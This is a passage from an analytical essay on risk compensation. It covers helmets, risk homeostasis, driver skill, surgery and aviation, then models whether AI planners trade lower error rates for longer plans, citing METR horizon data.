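| 1.5 m | +21% | +2% to +44% |
| 2 m | +46% | +13% to +89% |

Olivier and Walter preferred the 1 m limit, which many safety campaigns and some laws use, and concluded that helmets were not linked to close passing. But only about 5% of passes were that close, and the range in the table includes both a useful fall in close passing and a serious rise. They calculated that detecting a 22% rise in the odds of a close pass would take about 14,000 overtakes. They also argued that Walker's sample was so large that it risked a false positive, but a large sample makes trivial differences easier to detect without making false positives more likely.

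Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that a slightly different limit would have reversed the conclusion. In their new analysis, drivers passed an average of 0.23 standard deviations closer when the cyclist wore a helmet. They think this could matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum, because a general shift towards the cyclist would then also produce a few more crashes. Both sides agree that drivers passed slightly closer on average, but they disagree about whether the difference is dangerous.

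A larger weakness is that Walker was the only cyclist, and he knew both the hypothesis and when he was wearing the helmet. He could have ridden slightly differently without meaning to. Recording more drivers overtaking him would not fix this, but using several cyclists who did not know the study's purpose could.

Even if drivers did pass closer because of the helmet, they may not have been compensating for its protection. Walker offers two explanations. Drivers may think a collision would harm a helmeted cyclist less, which would be risk compensation for someone else's protection. Or they may think a helmeted cyclist is more experienced and less likely to swerve, so a collision seems less likely. An earlier British study found that drivers do see helmeted cyclists as more sensible and predictable.

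Walker also recorded 281 passes on one road, some while wearing a long wig so that he looked like a woman from behind. Drivers left him over 14 cm more space when he wore the wig, a bigger difference than the helmet made. Drivers clearly respond to how a cyclist looks, but this result doesn't show why. They might have thought a woman was less predictable, more fragile or owed more courtesy.

Few cycling accidents happen during overtaking, which limits the possible harm. In a British survey that Walker cites, overtaking collisions made up less than 4% of the accidents cyclists reported and almost 13% of those in official records for the same region. If closer passing made these collisions 20% more common, total cycling accidents would rise by less than 1% and officially recorded ones by less than 3%. The effect on deaths could be larger, since overtaking was the leading cause of cyclist deaths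 in a London survey.

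## Do people hold their risk at a fixed level?

The studies of belts, brakes and helmets suggest offsets of very different sizes. Under Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, every offset should eventually reach 100%, unless the safety measure changes how much risk people are willing to accept. Critics of the theory say that accident data have refuted it, and some also object that it cannot be falsified.

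### Wilde's thermostat

Wilde, a Canadian psychologist, presented the theory in 1982 and expanded it in the book *Target Risk* (1994). He meant the theory to cover diseases caused by people's habits as well as road accidents.

The expected benefits and drawbacks of risky and safe behaviour determine a person's target level of risk. The target rises with the benefits of risky behaviour, such as arriving sooner, and with the drawbacks of safe behaviour, such as wearing an uncomfortable seat belt. It falls with the drawbacks of risky behaviour, such as a repair bill, and with the benefits of safe behaviour, such as cheaper insurance. People can have a target above zero without enjoying danger, because travel is worth some danger to them.

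In *Accident Models* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, Wilde compares this process to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target level. If the perceived risk is below the target, they drive faster or pay less attention until the two match. If it is above, they take more care. Their behaviour produces the accident rate, which later affects how dangerous the road feels.

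A slow heater makes the temperature of a house swing up and down but doesn't change its average. Only a new setting does that, just as only a new target level of risk can permanently change the accident rate. Wilde allows one exception. Drivers who always overestimate the danger will be safer than they mean to be, in the same way that a thermometer that always reads too high keeps the house colder than its setting.

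Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives Wilde's formula for the total loss from accidents:

*A* = *R* × *H* × *N*

Here *R* is the average target risk per hour, *H* is the average number of hours each person spends on the road, and *N* is the population. If a town has 100,000 people who each travel 400 hours a year and accept an average loss of 50 cents an hour, accidents will cost the town $20 million a year. The formula has no term for cars or roads. A better road may lower the loss per kilometre, but if people use it to go further in the same 400 hours, the total is still $20 million.

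In *Risk and Freedom* (1985), the British geographer John Adams applied Wilde's work to seat belts, speed limits, road improvements and many other measures. In a later book, *Risk*, he proposed that everyone has a "risk thermostat", so that if engineers straighten a bend, for example, drivers speed up and return to the level of risk they were comfortable with. He added that past experience filters how people see costs and benefits, so two people may respond differently to the same bend.

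Adams also observed that children learning to walk or ride a bicycle balance the rewards they expect against the consequences of failing, and don't try to avoid all risk. But people can make this trade-off without holding their risk at a fixed level. The driver in the earlier model made it too, and returned to the old expected loss only if *g* was exactly 1.

### Sweden changes sides

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries per head fell sharply, although many people had feared more accidents. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that accident rates then returned to their previous levels within about a year. Wilde reports a similar fall and recovery in Iceland. In the published debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road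 safety*, the side defending risk homeostasis argues that drivers were extra careful until they found the roads less dangerous than they had thought.

Other things could have caused part of the fall. Sweden ran a huge publicity campaign and temporarily lowered speed limits, which could have saved lives whatever risk drivers were willing to accept. Some people may also have stayed off the roads until they felt more confident.

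Even if caution explains the whole fall, the episode can't show that people cancel a real safety gain. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor point out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that one side of the road is no more dangerous than the other. Once drivers were used to the right-hand side, they faced much the same danger as before, so almost any theory would predict a similar accident rate. A lasting change in danger would be a better test.

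### Wider lanes, reflector posts and rewards

Wilde does cite some lasting changes. In New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected highway sections and compared them with 586 km without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark on the sections with posts, and accidents per kilometre showed no sign of falling. Random selection makes this better evidence than most. The result is consistent with drivers offsetting the whole safety benefit, as are the accident counts from the Munich taxis.

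But a few cases of full offset are not enough to support a theory about all safety measures. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them, yet had a larger margin against skidding. Wilde also cites Adams's claim that belt laws had not reduced deaths, but later comparisons of US states contradict it for primary laws.

In 1998 Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams published a rebuttal of the theory. Among other things, they rejected Wilde's use of an article claiming that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively. Such comparisons can have the same self-selection problem as the helmet studies, because drivers choose their cars.

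Wilde has stronger evidence that motivation affects safety. He reports that at two American mines that rewarded workers for avoiding accidents, days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one and about 2% at the other. The schemes ran for 11 and 12 years, and their effect showed no sign of wearing off. Workers may have hidden minor injuries or returned to work sooner to keep their rewards, but that is unlikely to explain such large falls. Still, the success of rewards does not show that better equipment fails to improve safety.

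### Deaths per kilometre and deaths per person

US road deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, according to Evans's chapter on the Science Serving Society website. Wilde accepts that travel has become much safer per kilometre, but says that deaths per head showed no downward trend over the century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. Both can be true because people travelled much further, so whether risk looks fixed depends on whether it is measured per kilometre or per person.

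The steady death rate per head supports homeostasis only if people travelled further because travel had become safer. But people also became richer, cars became cheaper and suburbs spread, so they would probably have driven much more anyway. The rate may have stayed steady just because the increase in driving happened to offset the fall in risk per mile. In the United States, it later fell from about 26 deaths per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 10 in 2014.

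Wilde also states the theory in terms of risk per hour on the road, which is easier to test. Evans reports that deaths per unit of distance were over 800% higher on one class of rural road than on urban motorways. If drivers average 80 km/h on the rural roads, they would have to average more than 720 km/h on the motorways to face the same risk of death per hour. Wilde's formula includes the cost of all accidents, not only deaths, so this comparison isn't exact, but Evans argues that no reasonable correction could close the gap.

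In a 1986 paper, Evans compared the theory that people hold their risk at a fixed level with many kinds of accident data and found all of them incompatible with it. Evans concluded that road users can cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure but do not commonly do so.

According to Jackson, Wilde responded to such evidence by arguing that accident statistics leave out too much of the total loss to test the theory, so only experiments can test it reliably. That objection is fair for death counts, which exclude injuries and damaged cars, but it applies equally to the deaths per head that Wilde uses to support the theory.

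### Can drivers sense such small risks?

People can hold their risk at a fixed level only if they notice when it changes. In the 1980s, the psychologist Frank McKenna questioned whether people could detect changes in risks as small as those of ordinary driving. Suppose a driver crashes on average once in ten years, and a safety measure cuts this to once in twenty. The chance of going ten years without a crash rises only from 37% to 61%, so a driver who has had no crash in ten years can't tell from that whether the measure worked.

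In Wilde's theory, people can learn about risk from near misses, the news and accidents that happen to people they know, as well as from their own crashes. Evans thought that reading about safety changes, or noticing fewer injuries among acquaintances, would have a minuscule effect.

Drivers may instead regulate something they can feel. In 1964 Taylor measured the electrical response of drivers' skin, a sign of arousal, on different suburban roads. Jackson reports that the number of responses per minute stayed constant because drivers slowed where there were more hazards, such as side roads. This is some of the best evidence that drivers hold anything constant. But two roads that make a driver equally tense aren't necessarily equally safe, so the accident rate could change even if tension stayed constant.

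### Laboratory tests

In an experiment, researchers can count every accident and set the penalty for it. Jackson describes one that Wilde published with Claxton-Oldfield and Platenius in 1985. Players tried to press a button as close as possible to 800 milliseconds after a red light came on. They earned more the closer they came, but if they pressed too late, they had a 30% chance of a penalty in one condition and a 70% chance in the other. To lose the same amount in both conditions, they would have had to be late less than half as often in the 70% condition.

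The players partially compensated by pressing earlier when the penalty was more likely, but not early enough to avoid losing considerably more. Wilde and the other experimenters suggested that players may have cared more about doing well at the task than about money, but that doesn't explain why the players pressed earlier.

Veling's 1984 experiments fit a fixed target better. People chose how many digits to add up in two, four or eight seconds. When they had more time, they chose longer sums and got the same proportion wrong. But people who only wanted a high score could have done this too. A correct sum earned a point per digit, and a wrong one lost the same amount. If the chance of an error depends only on the number of digits per second, the most profitable pace and its error rate are the same however much time people have. (This ignores a short typing task that followed each error.)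 In another of Veling's experiments, people made fewer errors when they were less certain which digits would appear, so they did not always hold their error rate constant.

Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts in two sessions of 15 laps. Those who put on a seat belt for the second session sped up the most, but those who took one off did not slow down relative to the others. Jackson found that the drivers who put belts on had started out slower, which may have left them more room to improve.

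Jackson's own experiment used a driving simulator and 24 students, who each drove four ten-minute sessions. An accident cost them either 50 cents or two dollars, and the speed limit was either 40 or 60 km/h. As Jackson had predicted from Wilde's theory, they had fewer accidents when accidents cost more, but the speed limit made no clear difference. People would expect the first result whether or not they accepted homeostasis. The second is weak evidence, because an experiment with 24 people can easily miss a moderate effect.

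Hoyes and colleagues tested 70 people in another simulator. The cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 mph in one condition and at 30 to 40 mph in the other. The faster cars left less time to overtake before oncoming traffic arrived. In that condition, people pulled out less often when they could see an oncoming car, and they had fewer collisions with other vehicles. They also drove faster and closer to the car in front, so they did not become more careful in every way. Hoyes and colleagues took the fall in collisions as support for homeostasis, but if people return to a fixed risk, collisions should have stayed about the same. Drivers also had less reason to overtake faster cars, a criticism the researchers discuss, so the "riskier" condition may not have been riskier.

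### A target that can move

Hoyes and colleagues admit that the theory could have accommodated any result, because it allows for people reacting too much or too little at first. It can also explain any lasting change in accidents if people's target level of risk can change. For example, a forty-year fall in deaths per head could mean that people have become less willing to accept risk. Vrolix notes that the theory lacks a detailed account of how people set their targets or how to measure them. Without a separate measurement, researchers can infer a change in the target only from the accidents it is supposed to explain.

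Wilde's four costs and benefits make this problem worse. Seat belts and better brakes both reduce the expected cost of driving fast, which is one of the factors that determine the target. The theory therefore implies that they should change the target, but Wilde treats them as measures that leave it unchanged.

The experiments show the same confusion. In the button game, the researchers raised the expected cost of being late and predicted that the total loss would stay the same. Jackson predicted that a higher accident cost in the simulator would lower the target and therefore reduce the loss.

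Defenders of the theory can also protect it from contrary evidence by counting risks taken elsewhere. Wilde imagines a new kind of cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. In his example, smokers smoke twice as many and fewer people quit, so deaths from smoking rise. People then give up other unhealthy habits, and total deaths from lifestyle stay about the same. If people can likewise make up for a fall in road deaths by taking more risks at home or at work, road statistics alone can never be evidence against the theory.

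Evans called the theory "a moving nebulous target claiming everything and nothing". The charges that the theory is refuted and that it is untestable apply to different versions of it. The claim that drivers keep a constant accident risk per hour is testable and false, but it is very hard to test whether they keep to some target that nobody can observe and that may change at any time. To make the theory easier to test, researchers could measure people's willingness to take risks before introducing a safety measure, and state in advance what would count as a change in their target.

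### When people do compensate

Without a fixed target, the useful task is to predict when people will compensate and by how much. Hedlund proposed four conditions in the 2000 lecture:

- **The person notices the measure.** Drivers can't respond to a strengthened door they don't know about.
- **It affects them.** A measure that makes no difference to how the car feels or to what might happen to its driver gives the driver little to respond to.
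- **They have a motive to change.** Better brakes are more tempting to someone who is late than to someone out for a quiet drive.
- **They are free to change.** A lorry driver whose vehicle has a speed limiter can't use better brakes to go faster than the limiter allows.

These conditions fit much of the evidence. Drivers notice a wider lane, and most can use it to go faster. They seldom notice stability control, and it does little to help them arrive sooner. The second condition may be too strict, though. If drivers overtake a helmeted cyclist more closely because the helmet would protect the cyclist, they are responding to someone else's safety.

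When the Finnish police went on strike in 1976, there was little enforcement of speed limits for about two weeks. Average speeds rose by only 2 to 3 km/h on city streets and did not change on highways, but the number of drivers exceeding the limit by more than 10 km/h rose by 50 to 100%. Apparently most drivers had little wish to go faster even when they were free to, while a minority had wanted to speed all along. The Israeli speeding records suggested a similar split.

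People also compensate when conditions become more dangerous. Fuller had 12 army drivers follow another truck for 11 hours a day over four days, and they left longer gaps as they grew tired. Drivers therefore seem to adjust to both safer and more dangerous conditions, but they needn't return to the same level of risk each time. Engineers can build a planning algorithm with a fixed risk allowance, but there is no good evidence that people have one.

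People can also misjudge the danger. Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix describes, distinguished how safe a road is from how safe it feels. Safety improves when a measure increases actual safety more than perceived safety, and worsens when it increases perceived safety more. For example, a better view at a junction can cause more accidents if it makes drivers too confident. A measure can therefore have a large offset just because people overestimate its effect, and the offset may shrink as they learn what the measure does.

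## Do skilled people fail less, or attempt harder things?

Skill is the closest human counterpart to a capability gain in an AI planner, and skilled people usually know they are skilled. Whether they use that skill to fail less or to attempt harder things varies a great deal between drivers, surgeons, ships' captains and airlines. Much of the variation seems to depend on who decides how hard the task will be.

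Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, distinguishes what drivers can do from what they choose to do. Drivers usually choose their own speed and decide when to overtake or make a phone call, so a more skilled driver can use the extra skill to do more of these things instead of to drive more safely. Bus and tram drivers have less choice because a timetable sets their pace. In a Helsinki study covering 1947 to 1973, their crash rates were closely related to their scores on performance tests. Evans's earlier *Driver Behavior* (1991) describes two similar studies. Bus drivers in Calgary who processed information better in the laboratory had fewer crashes at work. British bus drivers showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance.

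These studies compared different people, so they don't prove that training a particular driver would prevent crashes. Someone who concentrates well in a test may also be more patient in traffic.

On an ordinary road, a small increase in speed can cancel a large gain in skill. Evans cites Swedish research in which the risk of a fatal crash rose with the fourth power of average speed. If training cut a driver's risk of a fatal crash by a third at any given speed, then by this formula driving 11% faster, at 89 km/h instead of 80, would cancel the whole gain. Studies of individual cars suggest that risk rises even more steeply, in which case a smaller increase would be enough.

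### Skid training

In the 1980s, new drivers in Norway took courses on driving in the dark and on slippery roads. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that the slippery-road course in the second phase of training increased accident risk for a couple of years, while the dark-driving course reduced it. Both effects appeared only among men. Christensen and Glad (1996) later used three methods to study a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three gave a higher estimated risk after the course, but only one result was statistically significant. Christensen and Glad were unsure whether the course did harm, but confident that it did not reduce accidents.

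Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. Researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of them licensed the year before the change, and about three quarters replied. The course had made no difference to accidents on slippery roads. In a smaller survey, drivers who had taken the course were more confident and less afraid of ice.

The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) lists Finland among the countries where skid training increased crashes, but the large Finnish survey does not support that claim. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV is more cautious in *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition*, describing the Nordic courses as having no effect or a harmful one. The federation also cites a review of six studies of emergency-skills courses, in which crash rates rose by 12%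 for car drivers and 45% for ambulance drivers.

The federation's main explanation is that drivers rarely use these skills and soon lose them, but remain confident. For example, a driver might correctly believe that 50 km/h is the fastest they can safely take an icy bend. After a course, they can take it at 52 but believe that 60 is safe. A year later, they can again manage only 50 but still believe that 60 is safe.

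*Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (Gregersen, 1996) tested part of this explanation by randomly assigning learners to one of two half-hour sessions. One group practised braking and swerving to become as skilled as possible. The other practised in a way meant to show them how limited and unpredictable their skills were. A week later, the first group rated their own skill more highly, but the two groups performed equally well.

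So the skid courses are weaker evidence about skill than they seem. If the drivers became bolder, they were responding to skill they had barely gained or had already lost. A driver who was much better on ice might go faster and still crash less.

The type of skill also matters. The federation describes work by McKenna, Horswill and Alexander in which training people to spot hazards made them take fewer risks, while training in car control made them take more. Someone who gets better at foreseeing trouble sees more reasons to slow down. An AI planner could likewise improve by predicting the results of its actions more accurately, and it might then reject plans it would previously have tried.

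*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 randomised trials of education for licensed drivers. In the 15 trials that reported crashes, educated drivers were 2% less likely to crash, with a plausible range from 4% less likely to 1% more likely. That rules out all but a very small benefit. But it does not show that drivers gained skill and then offset it by taking more risks, because they may have gained very little skill. Twenty of the 24 trials tested remedial education for drivers with bad records, and in some the education was only a letter or a manual. The reviewers chose not to include driving skill as an outcome, so they could not separate the two explanations.

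### Racing drivers on public roads

A racing licence is better evidence of real skill than a half-hour course. In the early 1970s, many enthusiasts thought racing drivers must be unusually safe on ordinary roads. The US road-safety agency considered a "Master Driver's License" that would have given highly skilled drivers special privileges.

In 1974 Allan Williams and Brian O'Neill, who later published a rebuttal of risk homeostasis, compared the driving records of 447 Sports Car Club of America members who held national competition licences with those of 1,053 other drivers of the same sex and similar age in Florida, New York and Texas. Heesch and Ng (2017), in *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, report that the racing drivers had more crashes in all three states, though in Texas the difference could have been chance. They also had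 significantly more speeding offences in every state.

The racing drivers travelled further, but according to Evans this explained only part of the difference. People who like speed may also be more likely to take up racing. Evans accepts that the drivers might have crashed even more often without their skill, but thinks this unlikely. Some of them may also have crashed before they learned to race, because Williams and O'Neill took their list of licence holders from 1971 but counted crashes from as early as 1965.

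A more recent survey found less difference. Heesch and Ng's *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions* compared 3,050 Australians who took part in motor sport with two groups of other drivers, at three levels of yearly mileage. In five of the six comparisons, the motor-sport participants were neither more nor less likely to have had a collision in the previous five years, and in the sixth they were more likely. The participants reported their own collisions, some may only have been passengers in races, and a motor-sport safety body helped fund the research.

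Neither study found that racing skill made people safer on the road. Skilled drivers may have used it to drive faster, as the speeding offences suggest. Alternatively, car control may prevent few crashes in ordinary traffic, where drivers more often fail to notice a hazard or misjudge it. If so, racing skill gave them little extra safety to trade for speed.

### Fuller's model

The psychologist Ray Fuller proposed a mechanism that would lead skilled drivers to attempt more. In his model, the difficulty of driving depends on the gap between the driver's ability and the demands of the task. Ability comes from physical and mental capacities, training and experience, and varies with things such as tiredness. The demands come from the road, the weather, other traffic and the driver's own speed. If they exceed the driver's ability, the driver loses control.

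Fuller argued that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving within a comfortable range, mainly by changing speed. When a driver becomes more skilled, the same road feels easier, so the driver speeds up until it feels as hard as before. When the driver is tired, the road feels harder and the driver slows down. In Fuller's model, drivers only have to notice how hard they are working, whereas Wilde's theory requires them to sense tiny changes in the chance of a crash.

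In this model, overconfident graduates of a skid course choose conditions that they can't handle, even though the driving feels no harder than usual.

In one of the experiments that Fuller and colleagues published in 2008, 40 people watched videos of roads at different speeds and rated how hard it would be to drive at each speed. The difficulty ratings rose steadily with speed. Feelings of risk rose almost exactly in step with difficulty, but estimates of the chance of a crash did not. When Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter had people steer in a simulator, difficulty also rose with speed, but not in a straight line.

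Such results show that people notice difficulty, but not that drivers hold it constant. Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers' speed*, argued that anything drivers regulate must pass two tests. It must change when the task gets harder and the driver can't adjust speed, and it must stay the same when the driver can. The second test is not enough alone, because things unrelated to driving also pass it, such as the number of coins in the driver's pocket.

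They had 24 people drive a simulator between rows of cones that left 10 to 90 cm of room on each side of the car. In two runs the speed was fixed, and in a third the drivers chose it. The drivers went faster where the lane was wider, as Fuller would expect. But the effort they reported still varied with lane width when they could choose their speed, so they had not kept difficulty constant. The skin response that Taylor had measured in 1964 failed the first test, and the time drivers had left before crossing the edge of the lane failed the second. The frequency of steering reversals passed both tests better than any of these measures.

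The evidence therefore favours a loose version of the model, in which drivers respond to difficulty without returning to a fixed level. Drivers may also have little reason to regulate their driving carefully in a simulator with no traffic and no danger. These experiments all changed the road or the speed but not the drivers' skill, so they can't show how much of a gain in skill a driver would use to attempt harder driving rather than to fail less.

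### More operations, fewer deaths in each

Surgeons widely adopted keyhole surgery for removing gallbladders after 1989. They work through a few small cuts using a camera, instead of making one long cut, and patients recover much sooner. Steiner and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical Rates and Operative Mortality for Open and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Maryland*, used records from all 54 acute care hospitals in Maryland to see how the numbers of operations and deaths changed. The last row of the table is the product of their figures.

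| Measure | Before | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removals per 1,000 residents | 1.69 (1987–1989) | 2.17 | +28% |
| Deaths per 100 operations | 0.84 (1989) | 0.56 | −33% |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 1.42 | 1.22 | −14% |

Steiner and colleagues concluded that total deaths had not fallen, because the extra operations made up for the lower risk of each one. Taken at face value, the figures give an offset of 57%, since deaths fell by 14% instead of 33%. But in a state of about 4.8 million people, that means deaths fell from roughly 68 a year to 58. This could easily be chance, so the true offset could be small or more than 100%.

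The surgeons were doing more operations, but not necessarily harder ones. Keyhole patients tended to be younger than those who had open surgery and were less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder. Adding easy cases lowers the average death rate even if the operation becomes no safer for anyone. If the 28% increase in operations had come entirely from patients who faced no risk, deaths per operation would have fallen by 22% with no change in risk for the other patients. The operation itself probably became safer, because the actual fall was larger and keyhole patients had much lower odds of dying even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups.

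Even if total deaths had stayed the same, patients could have been better off. Gallstones cause severe pain and sometimes dangerous infections. Many people who would have lived with them to avoid open surgery could now get relief at a small risk. A count of deaths during hospital stays for surgery leaves out this relief, along with any deaths that the extra operations prevented later. The argument is weaker for patients with mild symptoms, whose surgeons may have recommended an operation because it had become easy and paid well.

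*Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study of the same change in Connecticut, reports a 29% rise in operations without a rise in surgical deaths. It also reports technical complications in 4.7% of keyhole operations overall, but in only 0.98% of those performed after a surgeon's 75th. If experienced surgeons took on harder cases, this evidently didn't cancel out the benefit of their practice.

### Faster through the fog

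Organisations can also demand more after an improvement, even if their workers would have used it to make the job easier. David Woods, who studies how people manage complex and dangerous systems, and colleagues call this the law of stretched systems, an idea they credit to Larry Hirschhorn. Organisations tend to run close to their capacity, so they use any improvement to work faster or produce more. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American forces had equipment designed to reduce the strain on its operators, but commanders used it to demand more from them.

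The sociologist Charles Perrow described a similar pattern at sea in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Radar could help crews avoid collisions by showing them other ships in fog, but it also let captains keep up their speed, and owners wanted their ships to arrive on time. Sailors came to speak of "radar-assisted collisions". In July 1956 the liner *Andrea Doria* entered fog off Massachusetts and slowed only from 23 knots to about 22. It collided with another liner, the *Stockholm*, and 51 people died, although each crew had seen the other ship on radar.

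A single disaster can't show whether radar increased collisions overall, and captains had hurried through fog before radar. Measuring the offset would require the number of collisions per voyage in fog before and after ships got radar, and how many more voyages they made in bad weather.

The law of stretched systems has a similar limitation. It predicts that people will use an improvement to do more, but not how much more. It also doesn't predict whether they will fail as often as before, since an organisation can work much faster and still become safer.

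### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation fails less often than it used to. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate in *Airline safety* that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Even if boardings had grown tenfold between the two periods, total deaths would have fallen by about three quarters.

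Airlines had reasons to be bold, so a lack of incentive doesn't explain this. They used many safety gains to do things that would once have been too dangerous. For decades, American rules kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, regulators extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, which let airlines cross oceans with two engines instead of three or four. More accurate altimeters let aircraft at high altitudes fly 1,000 feet above one another instead of 2,000, and automatic landing systems let them land in thick fog. All of these changes saved money or allowed more flights.

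A limit on how much airlines could gain by taking more risks explains part of their safety record. Most airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s, because air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound and fuel is expensive. Airlines therefore could not profitably use better engines and navigation to fly much faster, the way a driver can use better brakes to drive faster. But they could still gain a lot by flying longer routes, spacing planes more closely and flying in worse weather, so the limit on speed can't be the whole explanation.

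Regulation seems to account for much of the rest. Before an airline could fly twin-engined aircraft further from land, it had to show regulators that the engines and its own maintenance were reliable enough. Air traffic controllers set the spacing between aircraft, and onboard recorders preserve evidence of what the crew did. The cases in the table suggest that such limits matter more than the size of the reward.

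| Case | Reward for attempting more | Outside limit | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus and tram drivers | Little | Timetable | Usually fewer among the more skilled |
| Racing drivers on public roads | Time saved, enjoyment | Speed limits that they often broke | No fewer, sometimes more |
| Gallbladder surgeons | Relief for more patients, more income | Few | Fewer per operation, total uncertain |
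| Ships with radar | Arriving on time | A rule to go at moderate speed in fog, often ignored | Effect unclear |
| Airlines | Lower costs, more routes | Approval based on evidence | Far fewer, both per flight and in total |

Airlines had as much to gain as shipowners, yet they kept most of the added safety. Shipping also had a rule, but captains could break it far from anyone who might stop them. The surgeons are the exception. They had few outside limits, yet their patients became less likely to die. They mostly used their new method on more patients, which does not make any single operation more dangerous.

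These five cases differ too much to settle the question. Light aircraft offer a closer comparison, because private pilots decide when and where to fly. In 2010 the US National Transportation Safety Board compared light aircraft that had electronic displays with similar ones that had dials. Those with electronic displays had fewer accidents overall but more fatal accidents per hour flown. Their pilots may have trusted the displays in conditions they would otherwise have avoided. However, owners also tended to use these aircraft for longer trips and fly them on instruments more often, and may have bought them for that purpose.

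Regulators could safely let airlines fly further from land because they had records of how often engines failed over many hours of flight, and they extended the limit in steps. The developer of an AI planner could similarly measure how often the planner fails on plans of one length before letting it attempt longer ones. This would work less well if longer plans failed in ways that never occurred in shorter ones.

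## Would a planning algorithm trade lower error for bolder plans?

A planning algorithm can shift to bolder plans without feeling safer, whereas a driver has to notice better brakes before driving faster because of them. The algorithm scores each available plan using an objective its designers wrote and an estimate of how often its actions go wrong, then picks the plan with the best score. If the estimated error rate falls, the scores of risky plans improve more than those of safe ones, so the algorithm may switch to a riskier plan. How much of the gain in accuracy goes into bolder plans rather than fewer failures depends on the objective and on which plans are available.

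### Longer plans

Suppose a planner makes fatal errors at a constant rate of *h* per hour of work, and a plan takes *T* hours. The chance of finishing without a fatal error is:

success = e^(−hT)

At an error rate of 5% an hour, a 10-hour plan succeeds 61% of the time. So does a 20-hour plan at 2.5% an hour, because *hT* is 0.5 in both cases. Halving the error rate therefore lets the planner double the length of its plans without failing more often.

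Whether a planning algorithm would do this depends on how much reward longer plans bring. Suppose a finished plan earns one point per hour of length and a failed plan earns nothing. For a plan of *T* hours and an error rate of *h* per hour, the expected score is T × e^(−hT), which is highest when *T* is 1/h. At that length, the planner succeeds 37% of the time whatever its error rate. Its best plan takes 20 hours at an error rate of 5% an hour and 40 hours at 2.5%. The longer plan offsets 100% of the gain in reliability, as in Trammell's model when *k* is zero. With 20-hour plans, the more accurate planner would succeed 61% of the time, but its expected score would be 12.1 points instead of 14.7.

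### Do AI agents err at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested the formula on METR's time-horizon data, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. If the error rate is constant, an agent's 50% time horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this simple curve fitted the results about as well as the one METR used, and suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure makes the whole task fail.

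The formula also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons. So agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant error rate would imply.

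Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Another researcher had fitted a curve that allowed the rate to change during a task, and for every model the fitted rate fell as the task went on. The new formula replaces *hT* with a term that grows roughly with the 0.6th power of task length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by only about 1.5. If an agent that succeeds half the time halved its error rate and took on tasks twice as long, it would succeed 59% of the time. Its tasks would have to be about 3.2 times as long for its success rate to fall back to 50%.

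But the apparent decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent errs at a constant 10% an hour on the easy ones and 100% an hour on the hard ones. Nearly all the long tasks it finishes will be easy, so the combined curve will look as if the agent errs less as it goes along, even though its error rate never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's usual curves cannot rule out a rate that is constant, or even rising, within each task.

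Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the error rate rises during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the rate appears to rise. In METR's older data, Zhao found signs of a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The results also depend on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, such as the attempts being independent. Even if the results hold, the apparent rise could come from errors that build on one another, or from tasks getting harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a human.

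### Success can stay fixed without a constant error rate

The argument about longer plans depends on whether progress changes the shape of the curve or only stretches it towards longer tasks, not on how this dispute is resolved. According to Ord, the shape has changed little as models have improved. METR likewise reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and the gap between them is not closing, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

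If progress only stretches the curve, an agent's chance of success depends on how long a task is relative to its horizon. Suppose the best choice for an agent with a one-hour horizon is a two-hour task. If its horizon grows to ten hours and its score is still proportional to task length, then at any given chance of success it can attempt a task ten times as long, worth ten times as much. The best choice is now a 20-hour task, and the agent fails as often as before.

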